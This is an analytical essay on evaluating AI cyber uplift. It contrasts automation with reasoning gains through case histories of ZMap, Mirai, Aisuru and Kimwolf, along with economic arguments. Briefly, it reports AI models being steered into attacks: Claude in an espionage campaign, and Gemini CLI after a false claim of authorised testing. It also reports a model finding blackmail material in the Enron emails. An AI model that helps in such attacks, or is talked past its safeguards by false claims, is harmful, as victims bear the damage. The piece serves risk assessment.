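# Separating automation uplift from reasoning uplift in evaluations of AI cyber capabilities

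## What uplift means and why its source matters

A cyberattack is an attempt to break into, steal from or disable someone else's computer systems, and attackers have automated parts of that work for decades. They write scripts, short programs that repeat a fixed series of steps, and run them against thousands of machines. More recently, they have also used general-purpose AI models, which can write code, look for weaknesses in software and operate other programs with little supervision. AI companies and government institutes test new models for these skills and publish the scores. To judge risk from these scores, one also has to ask whether a successful AI-assisted attack would have worked as well with a script instead.

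The question came up publicly in November 2025, when Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*. The report called a Chinese state-sponsored group's use of Claude for espionage "a fundamental shift". Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, estimated in an interview for CyberScoop's *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* that the same work would have taken about ten people. The British security researcher Kevin Beaumont objected that the techniques were "all off-the-shelf things which have existing detections". Jen Easterly, a former head of the US cybersecurity agency, wrote that outsiders still could not tell what AI had accelerated "versus what could have been done with standard tooling". Klein and Beaumont may both be right, since Klein was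 talking about labour and Beaumont about methods.

### A comparison, and what it compares with

Uplift is the difference between what an actor can do with an AI system and what the same actor can do without it. The baseline is what the actor can do with the people, conventional tools and older models already available. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) writes the comparison as a ratio, U = HAI / H. H is how well people perform a task with ordinary resources such as search engines and documentation, and HAI is how well they perform it when they also have the model. A ratio of 1 means that the model contributed nothing.

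The ratio depends heavily on H. Suppose that novices with a search engine break into 2 of 50 practice machines, and novices with a model break into 10. The ratio is 5. If the first group also had a free scanning program that got them into 10 machines, the ratio would fall to 1, although the model had not changed. NIST, the US standards agency, similarly advises developers in its draft guideline *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025) to look for what a model adds beyond the ordinary software attackers already use to automate parts of their work. Other baselines suit other purposes. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) start from attackers who make little or no use of AI, which is reasonable for estimating what AI as a whole adds to risk. A company deciding whether to release one more model would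 want its baseline to include the models already on the market.

Automation uplift comes from doing known attack steps more cheaply, faster or against more targets. For example, a criminal might try stolen passwords on company login pages, which any competent programmer could script. A model that writes the script and adjusts it for each site lets him cover a thousand companies in the time he used to spend on fifty. He could have done the same without the model, given more time or staff. NIST estimates this kind of gain with simple arithmetic. If a model takes over a task that takes up 20 per cent of an attacker's working time, the attacker can mount 1 / 0.8 = 1.25 times as many attacks, a rise of 25 per cent, assuming perfect efficiency. NIST doubts that the real relationship is so linear. Each additional target may be harder than the last, which would shrink the gain, or cheaper attacks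 may draw in new attackers, which would enlarge it.

Reasoning uplift comes from attack steps that the actor could not have carried out with conventional tools, however many times he tried. Suppose one of those thousand companies uses strong passwords and has installed every security update. The criminal's scripts fail there every time he runs them. A model then analyzes the code of a program the company uses and finds a vulnerability, a flaw that lets an outsider do something the system should prevent. It also writes an exploit, the code or input that takes advantage of the flaw.

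This is the case where H is zero in the ratio above, so U becomes infinite. Vaccaro and colleagues treat that result as a "novel-capability flag" that calls for the closest scrutiny. It is close to reasoning uplift but not quite the same, because novices who score zero in an afternoon may have needed only a better tool or a week to work.

The same step can also count as either automation uplift or reasoning uplift, depending on who takes it. An expert can take months to find an unknown flaw in well-tested software, so a model that finds one in a day saves the expert time and gives a novice something he could never have had. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, pictures this as a ladder on which every actor starts with some rungs already in place. Which rungs AI adds depends on which ones were missing. Evaluators can therefore classify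 uplift only for a particular actor attempting a particular step, not for a model by itself.

### Several names for nearly the same thing

There is no public standard for the terms "automation uplift" and "reasoning uplift". The closest published pair is in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, a Google DeepMind paper (Rodriguez, Popa et al., March 2025). It uses "throughput uplift" for increases in the scale and speed of attacks, and "capability uplift" for improvements in skill that let more actors launch sophisticated attacks. Throughput uplift closely matches automation uplift. Capability uplift is broader than reasoning uplift because it also covers novices who use a model to do what a ready-made hacking kit would have let them do anyway.

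NIST uses three categories: "automation" (more attacks per actor), "attainment" (a higher success rate) and "accessibility" (more actors). Attainment and accessibility can each come from new skill or from a more convenient version of an old tool. Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025), in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*, separate "operation scaling" from "novelty", meaning kinds of attack that were infeasible without AI. Novelty is a higher bar than reasoning uplift because the attack must have been infeasible for everyone, not just for the actor being assessed. *SoK* (2026), a survey of AI risks to critical infrastructure, distinguishes "skill democratization" from "scale and velocity amplification".

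The variety of labels is a problem because people measure different things under them. Vaccaro and colleagues found that AI companies test for uplift with different tasks, criteria and reporting practices, so one company's results cannot be compared with another's. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of the largest developers, concedes in *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) that its members have no agreed meaning for "significant" uplift, although their safety thresholds depend on the word. In *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, a trial published by the research organisation RAND in May 2026, Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues recommend that researchers standardise their uplift benchmarks.

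### The parts of an attack and the tests that imitate them

An attack usually has to pass through several stages before it achieves anything, and specialists call the sequence an attack chain. Rodriguez and colleagues use a standard version with seven links:

1. reconnaissance, or learning about the target
2. weaponization, or preparing the means of attack
3. delivery
4. exploitation of a weakness
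5. installation of the attacker's software
6. command and control, or steering that software from outside
7. actions on objectives, such as stealing data

A model may provide both kinds of uplift in a single attack chain. It can speed up reconnaissance that a script could have done, then supply an exploit that the attacker could not have written.

A zero-day is a flaw unknown to the software's maker, so no fix exists when an attacker first uses it. A one-day is a flaw already public but not yet fixed everywhere. Classing zero-days as reasoning and one-days as automation is only roughly right, because conventional testing programs were finding zero-days well before language models existed, and turning a published flaw into a working exploit can take real skill.

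An agent is a model that acts in steps through tools, looking at each result before it chooses the next step. The scaffold is the software around the model that supplies its tools, prompts and memory. In the campaign that Anthropic disrupted, Claude ran inside a scaffold that people had built for the purpose and used existing open-source tools to scan the targets. Klein told CyberScoop that building this scaffold was the hardest part of the system. Some of what looks like the model's contribution to an attack may therefore be the work of the engineers who built the scaffold.

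Evaluators rely heavily on two kinds of test. A capture-the-flag task is a self-contained security puzzle, which the agent solves by finding a hidden string of text. A cyber range is a simulated network in which the agent must complete an attack made up of many linked steps. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, used two cyber ranges in *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*. One involves a 32-step attack on a corporate network, and the other a 7-step attack on an industrial control system.

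### What turns on the answer

TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked to automate* quotes Tim Mitchell, a researcher at the security company Sophos, on what the Anthropic case meant for defenders. He said that if the attackers had put an AI agent in charge of existing tools, defenders had "nothing new to defend against" but much less time to notice and respond.

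Automated attacks at scale call for defences that organisations should have had anyway. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), a paper on export controls for AI models, describes an era of high-volume, high-speed hacking in which attackers still cannot get into systems with sound basic security. Strong passwords and prompt patching therefore remain valuable, but many organisations have neither and have got by because nobody bothered to attack them. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) predicts that far fewer of them will go unnoticed once attackers can reach more targets in less time. NIST notes that some victims yield too little to justify a human expert's effort, and that automation could make them worth attacking.

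Providers can also limit bulk misuse. The Frontier Model Forum gives the example of monitoring for a user who sends many queries within an hour, each more specific about how to exploit a flaw. Such monitoring covers only attackers who use a provider's service. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points out that anyone can run a capable open-weight model, one whose parameters are free to download, where the provider cannot monitor its use.

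New capability needs a different response, because a company cannot install a patch that nobody has written. The response has to start earlier, with decisions about who may use the model and how soon. The Frontier Model Forum lists staged release, which starts with vetted security professionals, and programmes that give trusted defenders fuller access than the public. These measures give defenders time to find and repair flaws before attackers get similar skill without safeguards. When AISI tested GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from June 2026, it performed about as well on narrow cyber tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model from February. That suggests defenders with early access have roughly four months, which is short for an organisation that takes three months to approve a software update.

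Misjudging the source of uplift does harm either way. If a government restricts a model that only speeds up scripted tasks, attackers can return to their scripts while defenders lose a useful tool. If it responds to a real increase in attackers' skill with advice about passwords, even well-run organisations stay exposed.

Automation uplift is not necessarily less dangerous than reasoning uplift. Mirai, a program that took over poorly protected household devices in 2016, caused large disruptions without any AI. Speed can also defeat an otherwise sound defence, because a patch for a one-day protects nobody if the exploit arrives first. The Frontier Model Forum leaves open how to weigh a small advantage for many novices against a large one for a single attacker, and a test of the model alone probably could not settle that.

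### Why a score does not show the kind of uplift

An agent that captures a flag may have worked out something difficult, run a familiar technique very quickly, or remembered the answer, since solutions to many capture-the-flag puzzles are public and can end up in a model's training data. The score is the same in each case. NIST adds that these puzzles are smaller and simpler than real software, and that their makers guarantee a solution exists, which no real attacker can count on. Results also do not carry over reliably from one set of puzzles to another. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites an AI system that placed in the top 3 per cent of a high-school-level contest and then failed every challenge in a professional one. Cyber ranges are closer to a real attack, but the Frontier Model Forum notes that they may not include defenders.

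A high score on a realistic task can still mean little uplift if the task was never what held attackers back. Lukošiūtė and Swanda give the example of phishing, the use of deceptive messages to get people's passwords or money. Language models write such messages well, but the FBI's complaint centre recorded no notable increase in phishing in 2023, after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. An industry group that counts phishing attacks saw a sudden drop that year, which it attributed to the closure of a service that had given away free internet domain names. Lukošiūtė and Swanda infer that writing the email was probably not the bottleneck, though they allow that attackers may have been slow to adopt the new tools. To detect a case like this, an evaluator needs to know how far attackers got with the tools they already had, which a test of the models' prose would not show.

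## What mass scanning and the Mirai botnet did without AI

What a model adds depends on what attackers could already do with fixed programs, in which people wrote every step beforehand. One such program, a scanner, contacts huge numbers of machines to find which ones answer. Another, botnet software, also takes over the machines it finds, so one operator can command thousands or millions of them.

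### Probing the whole internet from one machine

Every machine that outsiders can reach directly over the internet has a numerical address. IPv4, the older of the two addressing systems, allows about 4.3 billion addresses. With the scanning software of the early 2010s, contacting all the public ones took weeks or many computers. *ZMap* (Durumeric, Wustrow and Halderman, 2013) presented a free scanner that could contact them all in under 45 minutes from one mid-range machine on a university building's normal network. Each run tested one port, a numbered channel on which a machine accepts a particular kind of connection, such as web traffic.

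ZMap gained most of its speed by doing less than Nmap, the standard scanner at the time. Nmap kept a record of every address it had contacted, waited for a reply and tried again if none came. ZMap keeps no such record, and one part of the program sends a single probe to each address as fast as the hardware allows while another part collects the replies.

The program still has to reach every address once, in a scrambled order so that no single network receives a flood of probes. ZMap starts from a random number and repeatedly multiplies it by a suitably chosen constant, each time keeping only the remainder after division by the prime number 2³² + 15. The sequence runs through the entire address range before it repeats. The program has to store only the constant, the starting point and the current position to keep its place.

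ZMap sent about 1.4 million probes a second, enough to cover some 3.7 billion addresses in 44 minutes. It was more than 1,300 times faster than Nmap on its most aggressive default settings. Durumeric and his co-authors estimated that one probe per address found 98 per cent of the machines that were listening. They had solved a hard problem in roughly 8,900 lines of code, and anyone who downloaded the code could use it without understanding the mathematics.

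They also saw that attackers could use fast scanning to exploit a newly discovered flaw across the internet within hours. One of their own test scans found 3.4 million devices with flaws that were already public.

*Ten Years of ZMap* (Durumeric, Adrian and colleagues, 2024) attributes 33 per cent of all internet-wide scanning traffic in early 2024 to ZMap. This is probably an undercount, because some modified copies send probes without the mark that identifies ZMap. Its developers also redesigned it for connections ten times faster than the original, which at full speed would cut the 44-minute scan to about four and a half minutes.

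Most of this traffic comes from security companies and cloud providers, many of them looking for their customers' exposed machines. Attackers use ZMap too, and between 2021 and 2023 the makers of two families of botnet software built it into their programs. The two uses are often hard to tell apart from the outside because a probe looks the same whoever sends it.

Scanning covers only reconnaissance, the first stage of an attack. Durumeric and colleagues note that ZMap alone finds only potential services, and that other programs must do most of the work of determining what is actually there.

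### A short list of factory passwords

Routers, security cameras and video recorders often ship with a default username and password that their owners never change. In 2012 a botnet called Carna used such logins to take over 420,000 devices. *Understanding the Mirai Botnet* (Antonakakis, April and colleagues, 2017) identifies Carna as the first botnet built this way from household and other small connected devices.

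Mirai appeared in August 2016 and relied on the same weakness. An infected device sent probes to random addresses and, like ZMap, kept no record of them. When a suitable device answered, the program tried ten username-and-password pairs drawn at random from a built-in list of 62. If one worked, the program reported the address and login to a server, and a second program installed Mirai on the new device. The new device then started scanning as well while it waited for commands from the operator's central server.

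None of this was sophisticated. The 62 pairs contained only 46 different passwords. If the program was equally likely to choose any pair, a visit to a device whose login was on the list had roughly a one-in-six chance of trying the right one. A failed visit mattered little because so many devices were scanning that another would eventually try the same target. The older BASHLITE family of botnet software had worked in much the same way, with six usernames and 14 passwords. Mirai's makers mainly added a faster scanner and the factory logins of particular cameras and routers.

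Even so, the program ran almost the whole attack chain by itself, from finding a victim to installing the software and connecting the device to the control server. People only prepared the software in advance and later chose whom to attack with the devices. Running for weeks without supervision is therefore not enough to show that an attack used AI.

### How far and how fast Mirai spread

Antonakakis and colleagues could track Mirai closely because its probes had a recognisable quirk. They looked for it in the records of a network telescope, which passively logs the traffic sent to a block of addresses, in this case 4.7 million of them. They counted 116.2 billion Mirai probes over seven months. Chance alone would have produced about 86 packets with the same quirk.

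They combined these records with several other sources. Internet-wide scans helped them identify the infected devices. Decoy devices (honeypots) collected copies of the software, and a public malware archive supplied more, for a total of 1,028 samples. Akamai, a company that delivers and protects websites, ran a program that posed as an infected device and recorded the operators' orders. Three companies that had been attacked contributed data on the attacks.

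The probes came from 55.4 million addresses, far more than the number of infected devices, because internet providers regularly give their customers new addresses. The researchers therefore counted only the devices that were scanning at the start of each hour.

| Time | Infected devices |
|---|---|
| First minute, 1 August 2016 | 834 |
| First 10 minutes | about 11,000 |
| First 20 hours | about 64,500 |
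| September 2016 | 200,000 to 300,000 |
| End of November 2016 | about 600,000 |
| End of February 2017 | about 100,000 |

Early on, the number of devices infected by Mirai doubled every 76 minutes. Earlier worms, programs that spread from machine to machine by themselves, had grown faster. Code Red doubled every 37 minutes and Blaster every nine. Mirai can't have kept up even its slower pace for long, because at that rate the 11,000 devices infected after ten minutes would have become more than 500 million after 20 hours. Antonakakis and colleagues offer several possible reasons for the slow start, including the low success rate of the password guessing and the limited capacity of the devices, most of which scanned at an estimated rate of under 250 bytes a second.

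### What the devices did

Mirai's operators used the devices for distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attacks, in which many machines send a target so much traffic that it cannot serve its real visitors. On 21 September 2016 they attacked Krebs on Security, the journalist Brian Krebs's blog, with 623 gigabits of traffic per second. That was 35 times the average attack on the site since 2012 and about twice the largest previous attack on a named victim. Mirai had roughly 330,000 devices that day. If all of them took part, each sent an average of about two megabits per second, less than streaming a high-definition film requires.

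A month later, attacks on Dyn disrupted Amazon, Netflix, PayPal, Twitter and other large sites. Dyn ran part of the domain name system, which translates website names into numerical addresses, so its customers became hard to reach although nobody had attacked them directly. The same attack commands also listed PlayStation's servers, and Antonakakis and colleagues think the attacker was targeting gaming services and disrupted the other sites by accident.

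"Understanding the Mirai Botnet" concluded that "novice malicious techniques" could threaten even some of the best-defended targets. This matters for the baseline because Mirai's source code has been public since 30 September 2016, and a novice that year who could get it running had a tool for infecting thousands of devices. In the months after the release, the researchers found 33 groups of control servers with no infrastructure in common, which suggests many different operators. If a novice in 2026 does the same with a model's help, the model may have saved him some trouble with the set-up, but that would be automation uplift at most.

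### One new exploit on top of old automation

The number of infected devices roughly doubled at the end of November 2016, mainly because of a new exploit rather than password guessing. Someone had added code to exploit a flaw in the system internet providers use to manage their customers' routers remotely. The network telescope first recorded probes of this system on 26 November, and Deutsche Telekom, Germany's largest telecoms company, suffered a major outage at about the same time.

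The outage hit around 900,000 customers' routers. That is more devices than the botnet contained at its peak, so many of the routers must have failed without ever joining it.

Somebody with enough skill had to find the flaw, or at least turn it into a working exploit. The exploit was a small addition compared with its effect, because everything else was already in place: the scanner, the installation program, the control servers and a few hundred thousand devices to spread from. If a model had written the exploit for an operator who could not have obtained it otherwise, the reasoning uplift would have come from that one step, and automation that didn't involve AI would have multiplied its effect. An evaluator who recorded only that the model had written an exploit for one type of router would have badly underestimated the harm.

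The gain did not last. Deutsche Telekom soon updated its routers automatically. Several European providers had risen up the list of most infected networks within days, but by 10 December they had dropped back down. The remaining infected devices were much the same population as before, mostly in South America and Southeast Asia, and still had their factory passwords.

### Where the programs stopped

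The original Mirai could not infect a device with a good password, however many times it tried. When the login failed, it had no other way in and no means of devising one. Restarting a device removed the infection, but the next probe could reinfect it if the owner had not changed the password.

Mirai changed only when people rewrote it. In August and September 2016 its makers added passwords, disguised the program on infected devices and reorganised the control servers. After the code became public, other operators wrote dozens of new password lists. These changes did not reliably produce larger botnets. One operation that kept adding passwords ranked only 19th of the 33 by a rough measure of size. The largest, which carried out the attack on Dyn, showed no sign of having changed its software.

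Defenders could therefore reduce infections in ways the software could not reverse. Between September 2016 and February 2017, the number of infected devices fell by 98.5 per cent on Telefónica Colombia's network, and by 80 and 90 per cent on two other heavily infected networks. Antonakakis and colleagues suspect that some network operators had intervened.

The programs were also no use for breaking into a particular target. Mirai's operators chose which websites to flood, but flooding a website requires no access to it. The devices they infected were whichever ones happened to answer. Brazil, Colombia and Vietnam accounted for 41.5 per cent of them, and criminals regarded machines in such regions as low quality. An operator who wanted the patient records of one hospital in Munich would have got nothing from Mirai unless the hospital had a camera with a factory password. Even then, he would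 have had to get from the camera to the database himself, because the program contained no instructions for doing so.

A human intruder who fails at the login page looks for another way in, such as a forgotten server or a supplier with weak security. A model that did this for someone who could not do it alone would provide reasoning uplift.

### The same method ten years later

Botnets descended from Mirai have continued to appear. *Analyzing The Mirai IoT Botnet and Its Recent Variants*, a 2025 survey of Mirai and its descendants, reports that one of them, Satori, peaked at almost 700,000 devices. Aisuru, a much larger descendant, emerged in late 2024. In the third quarter of 2025, Cloudflare, a company that protects websites from DDoS attacks, estimated Aisuru's size at one to four million devices.

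In October 2025, Aisuru's operators used their botnet to start a second one, Kimwolf. According to KrebsOnSecurity (2026), Kimwolf spread in a new way that reached devices inside protected home networks. *Kimwolf Exposed*, an analysis by the Chinese security laboratory XLab, describes its functions as "not complex" overall. XLab took over one of the addresses from which Kimwolf's devices collected commands, and on 4 December about 1.83 million IP addresses contacted it. From this and other evidence, XLab concluded that Kimwolf had infected more than 1.8 million devices, most of them TV boxes.

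As with the Deutsche Telekom exploit, one new technique had a large effect, and others soon used it too. The security company Synthient disclosed the underlying weakness on 2 January 2026. This slowed Kimwolf somewhat, but rival operators copied the method and competed for the same devices. Kimwolf also still relied on people to adapt it. Unknown parties disabled its control addresses at least three times, and each time the operators had to move the botnet to new ones.

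Paganini (2026), in *Record-breaking 31.4 Tbps DDoS attack hits in November 2025, stopped by Cloudflare*, reports a 35-second flood from the Aisuru and Kimwolf botnets that peaked at 31.4 terabits per second, about fifty times the 2016 attack on Krebs. Aisuru, Kimwolf and two competing botnets had infected more than three million devices by March 2026, when American, Canadian and German authorities moved against them, according to the U.S. Justice Department's *Authorities disrupt world’s largest IoT DDoS botnets responsible for record breaking attacks* (2026). In May, KrebsOnSecurity reported, Canadian police arrested a 23-year-old from Ottawa on suspicion of building and running Kimwolf.

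The takedown may have had some delayed effect. Cloudflare (2026) recorded 251 attacks of more than one terabit per second between July and September, down from 805 in the previous quarter. But the total number of network-level attacks, most of them short and small, was about three times that of a year earlier. New variants were also appearing. *New Mirai-Based Linux Botnet ‘Evooo1Bot’ Turns Victims Into Proxies* (Poireault, 2026) describes one that still builds on the Mirai framework.

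It is not clear whether AI contributed to the growth of Aisuru and Kimwolf. The Justice Department, KrebsOnSecurity and Cloudflare's third-quarter report all discuss these botnets without mentioning any use of AI by the operators. They may still have used it, since code written partly by a chatbot need not show any trace of that. The trade magazine Pipeline cites the network operator Arelion's view that AI has greatly lowered the barrier to complex DDoS attacks. Arelion may be right about the market in general, but its view is not evidence about how anyone built Aisuru. Mirai grew to 600,000 devices before such chatbots existed, so a botnet's size alone does not show whether AI helped build it.

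The use of AI is better documented in other cases. In July 2026, *Russian hacker turns Gemini CLI into a hacking agent, creates small-scale botnet* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported on a man who had told Google's AI agent that he was an authorised security tester. In August, Joe Security described an "AI-assisted" botnet controller in *ToxNetV2*.

In a third case, from September, an AI model plays a modest part. The x47.c botnet, which infects Windows computers, uses xAI's Grok model to help it stay on them. *New x47.c Windows Botnet Weaponizes xAI Grok, AI API Draining* (Arghire, 2026) reports that Grok chooses from a set of predefined actions. Grok may choose better than a simple rule would, but somebody still had to write every action.

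## Why scripts scale and tailored attacks did not

The programmer of a botnet like x47.c writes each action once and can then attack another thousand victims with very little extra work. Someone who wants to break into particular hospitals has to study each one separately. Cormac Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, built an economic argument on this difference in *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* (2010). He wanted to explain why so few people seemed to come to harm online, even though close to two billion used the internet and many of them neglected basic precautions.

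Herley calls an attack scalable if its cost hardly depends on the number of people attacked. A later paper, Herley's *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, writes this as

C(2N) ≪ 2 · C(N)

where C(N) is the cost of attacking N people. In other words, doubling the number of victims adds very little to the bill. Mass phishing emails fit this description, and so do worms. In a non-scalable attack the cost rises in proportion to N, because the attacker has to put some effort into each victim. Herley's examples include phishing messages based on research into the recipient, and attempts to guess someone's password from the name of her dog.

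Suppose a criminal spends $10,000 on a script that reaches a million people. He makes a profit if he earns more than one cent per person on average, including those who never respond. If he instead spends $500 of labour on each person, he has to earn more than $500 per person on average, however many people he attacks. Threatpost's *The Economics of Targeted Attacks* quotes Herley advising the owner of a scalable attack to "attack everyone as often as possible".

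The targeted attacker reaches far fewer people, so he needs victims who are much wealthier than average and whose wealth he can see from outside. Fewer than 2 per cent of Americans had even above-average wealth when Herley wrote, because a small number of very rich people pull the average up. Everyone else is a poor prospect for an attack that takes individual effort. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011) returns to the example of the dog's name. Knowing it may occasionally get an attacker into a bank account, but learning the names of a million people's dogs would cost far more than the information is worth.

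Scalable attacks also have drawbacks. An attacker who contacts millions of people alerts defenders and shows rival criminals what works, as Kimwolf's operators found when others copied their method. Herley also thinks that most kinds of attack do not scale, although the scalable ones account for most of what ordinary users see.

### Finding a victim worth the effort

Herley's condition for a profitable attack is E{G} − C > 0, where E{G} is the average gain, counting failed attacks, and C is the average cost. The cost includes finding the victim and turning access into money, both of which a test of hacking skill leaves out.

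Worthwhile victims are hard to find. Suppose that one person in 10,000 is worth attacking, and that the attacker breaks even if one attack in 20 succeeds. He can observe some traits from outside, such as occupation or address. To reach one success in 20, he needs a trait that is 500 times as common among worthwhile victims as in the whole population (1/20 divided by 1/10,000).

Few tests in any field are that good. Herley gives the example of mammograms, which detect about 94 per cent of breast cancers and wrongly flag about 6.5 per cent of healthy women, a ratio of 14.5. If an attacker applied an equally good test to a million people, 100 of them worth attacking, he would pick out 94 of the 100, along with about 65,000 people who would earn him nothing. Only one in roughly 700 attacks would succeed, and he would go broke. He could be stricter about whom he attacks, but then he would miss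 most of the worthwhile victims.

*Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* applies similar reasoning to companies. It cites UK government figures from 2025 in which only 32 per cent of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks, and 40 per cent used two-factor authentication, a second check beyond the password. If weak security were enough to attract a skilled intruder, most British businesses would be in constant trouble. The paper argues that they avoided this because there were far fewer trained attackers than vulnerable companies, partly because legitimate software jobs pay well for the same skills.

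### Turning access into money

An attacker who gets into a bank account still has to get the money out. Banks can reverse most transfers once they discover a fraud, so thieves recruit "money mules", who receive the stolen money and send it on irreversibly. Each mule can be used for only one or two transfers. Herley concludes that the supply of mules, rather than the supply of passwords, limits the business, and he mentions anecdotal reports of stolen logins selling for fractions of a penny per dollar in the account. Infected computers were also cheap. One market paid $100 to $180 per thousand in rich countries, or less than 20 cents each.

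WannaCry, a 2017 worm that locked the files on hundreds of thousands of computers and demanded a ransom, is an extreme case. According to *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, it caused more than $4 billion in losses and brought in about $250,000, which is around a dollar per computer at most. Investigators attributed it to North Korea, whose motive remains unclear, so profit may not have been the goal. Either way, every victim received the same demand, whether the computer held holiday photographs or hospital records. A person could have looked through each victim's files and asked for what they were worth, but nobody could have done that by hand for hundreds of thousands of computers.

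### When a model does the tailoring

All of this assumes that a person has to put in the effort each victim requires. If a model can study each victim and adapt the attack instead, attacks that used to be non-scalable start to scale. Lukošiūtė and Swanda expect attackers to adopt AI because it could turn work "previously limited by human work" into campaigns against many people at once. They give the example of investment scams in which a fraudster spends weeks winning a victim's trust. One person can keep up only so many of these conversations, but a model could hold thousands.

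This also makes it harder to know which skill to test. Lukošiūtė and Swanda cite another of Herley's arguments, that some scammers make their emails deliberately unconvincing. A sceptical reader who answers a convincing email wastes hours of the scammer's time before backing out, while someone who answers an absurd one is likely to pay. An evaluator who measures how well a model writes phishing emails may therefore be measuring a skill this kind of scammer doesn't want. He would have more use for a model that can handle the replies. If a model did that cheaply, sceptical readers would waste less of his time and he would have less reason to write badly.

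The arithmetic of finding victims changes in the same way. In the example above, suppose each success brings in $40,000 and each attack takes $2,000 of an expert's time, so one attack in 20 has to succeed. If a model does the work for $200, one in 200 is enough, and the attacker needs a sign that is only 50 times as common among worthwhile victims as among other people, instead of 500 times. At about $58 per attack, a test no more accurate than a mammogram would be enough. Many people who were safe because they were not worth attacking are now at risk, even though the attacker is no better at choosing victims or breaking in.

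In *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (2025), Nicholas Carlini and colleagues extended the argument to both finding flaws and profiting from them. Human experts look for difficult flaws in products with millions of users, because a flaw in a minor product isn't worth their time. A model could look for easy flaws in thousands of minor products. It could also read the files on each infected machine and set the ransom accordingly, which WannaCry could not do. To show this was practical, they gave a model the emails of Enron, the American energy company that collapsed in 2001. Without human help, it found material suitable for blackmail, including evidence of an executive's affair with another employee. They thought some of their attacks still cost too much for wide use in 2025, but expected that to change as models became cheaper.

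This is a serious objection to separating automation uplift from reasoning uplift. The blackmailer's gain depends on the model's ability to understand what it reads, even though it looks like automation because he does a familiar thing to more people. No script could have found the affair, because whoever wrote it would have had to know what to look for in each mailbox. Without the model's understanding, the blackmailer could only send everyone the same demand.

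### Old techniques, fitted to each victim

One reply is that an attack can be new in scale while using only old techniques. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre took roughly this view in an assessment of the period to 2027. It expected AI to increase the volume and impact of intrusions by improving existing methods "rather than creating novel threat vectors".

The NCSC had a similar experience in autumn 2026. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*, reports that the agency had seen many more AI-assisted attacks since September. The attackers were using agent software originally built for authorised security testing. The agency said that "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel", and that a typical attacker could get the agents' tools anyway. It nevertheless described the software as giving "an uplift in capability", because it works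 faster than a person, searches exhaustively, learns immediately from its failures and costs little to run. Both statements make sense if the capability is being able to check every company for every known weakness.

The break-in at Equifax, an American credit agency, shows what that patience can achieve. In March 2017 the makers of a widely used piece of web software announced a serious flaw and how to fix it. Equifax began patching almost at once but missed one old web application. Intruders got in through it in May and took the records of about 148 million Americans. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* treats this as a typical failure. Equifax relied on its employees to remember what ran where, although auditors had told it years earlier to keep an accurate inventory. The flaw was public and the fix was free, but the intruders still needed a reason to look hard at Equifax, and its huge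 store of financial records gave them one. A regional furniture chain with the same forgotten application would probably have escaped in 2017, but would be less likely to escape an AI agent that checks every company.

Such an agent provides automation uplift to a skilled intruder who lacked only the time to look at every company, even though the agent has to reason about each network and a script could not replace it. The objection therefore shows that reasoning can produce automation uplift, and that comparing agents only with scripts will not reveal which kind of uplift an attacker has gained. The two kinds still differ. The skilled intruder's new victims can still protect themselves with ordinary measures, and the NCSC said that good basic practice would prevent nearly everything it had seen. The agents it observed were also noisy and easy to detect, though it warned that later ones might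 be quieter.

The reply is weaker against Carlini's thousands of minor products. Their flaws may be of a familiar type and found with a well-known technique, but any that nobody has found before are still zero-days. A small company with its own booking system, written by a contractor who has since retired, could follow all the standard advice and remain exposed. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* adds that one flaw often points to similar ones elsewhere in the same code, so a model could keep several in reserve and continue its attack after one is patched.

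### Google DeepMind's search for the expensive stages

Rodriguez and colleagues at Google DeepMind treat both kinds of uplift as reductions in the resources an attack requires, so they don't have to choose between them. They reason that some stages of an attack, such as finding an unknown flaw, have taken so much time and expertise that only well-resourced groups could attempt them. In their view, the main danger is that AI will make those stages require far less of both.

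Their method borrows from the way economists measure inflation. A statistics office tracks the price of a fixed basket of goods, and Google DeepMind proposes to track the cost of a basket of typical attacks, which it would update as attackers change their habits. To fill the basket, Rodriguez and colleagues studied more than 12,000 cases in which people had tried to use AI in cyberattacks, along with records of major incidents. They looked for attacks that were common, harmful and likely to benefit from AI, and settled on seven types:

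- phishing
- malicious software, such as ransomware
- denial of service
- man-in-the-middle attacks, in which the attacker secretly intercepts traffic between two parties
- SQL injection, in which a website passes an attacker's input to its database as a command
- zero-day attacks
- cross-site scripting, in which a web page runs an attacker's code in its visitors' browsers

The 12,000 cases are good evidence of what attackers wanted from AI at the time. The published examples are mostly modest, such as looking up known flaws, fixing scripts, and making a fraudulent business email more persuasive. The cases are weaker evidence of what AI could do, because the collection records attempts rather than successes and omits attackers Google's analysts never noticed.

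Rodriguez and colleagues next looked for the bottlenecks, the stages that cost an attacker most. They used detailed timelines of real break-ins from Mandiant, Google's incident response business, and asked experts to estimate the relative cost of each stage in historical attacks. An evaluator would then test the model on the bottlenecks and measure its effect on cost in four ways.

| Measure | What the evaluator looks at |
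|---|---|
| Time | How long the model takes, compared with a person or conventional tools |
| Success rate | How reliably the model completes the task |
| Skill required | How much expertise the user still needs, judged by signs such as the complexity of the prompts |
| Repeatability | Whether the model can do the same task against many targets |

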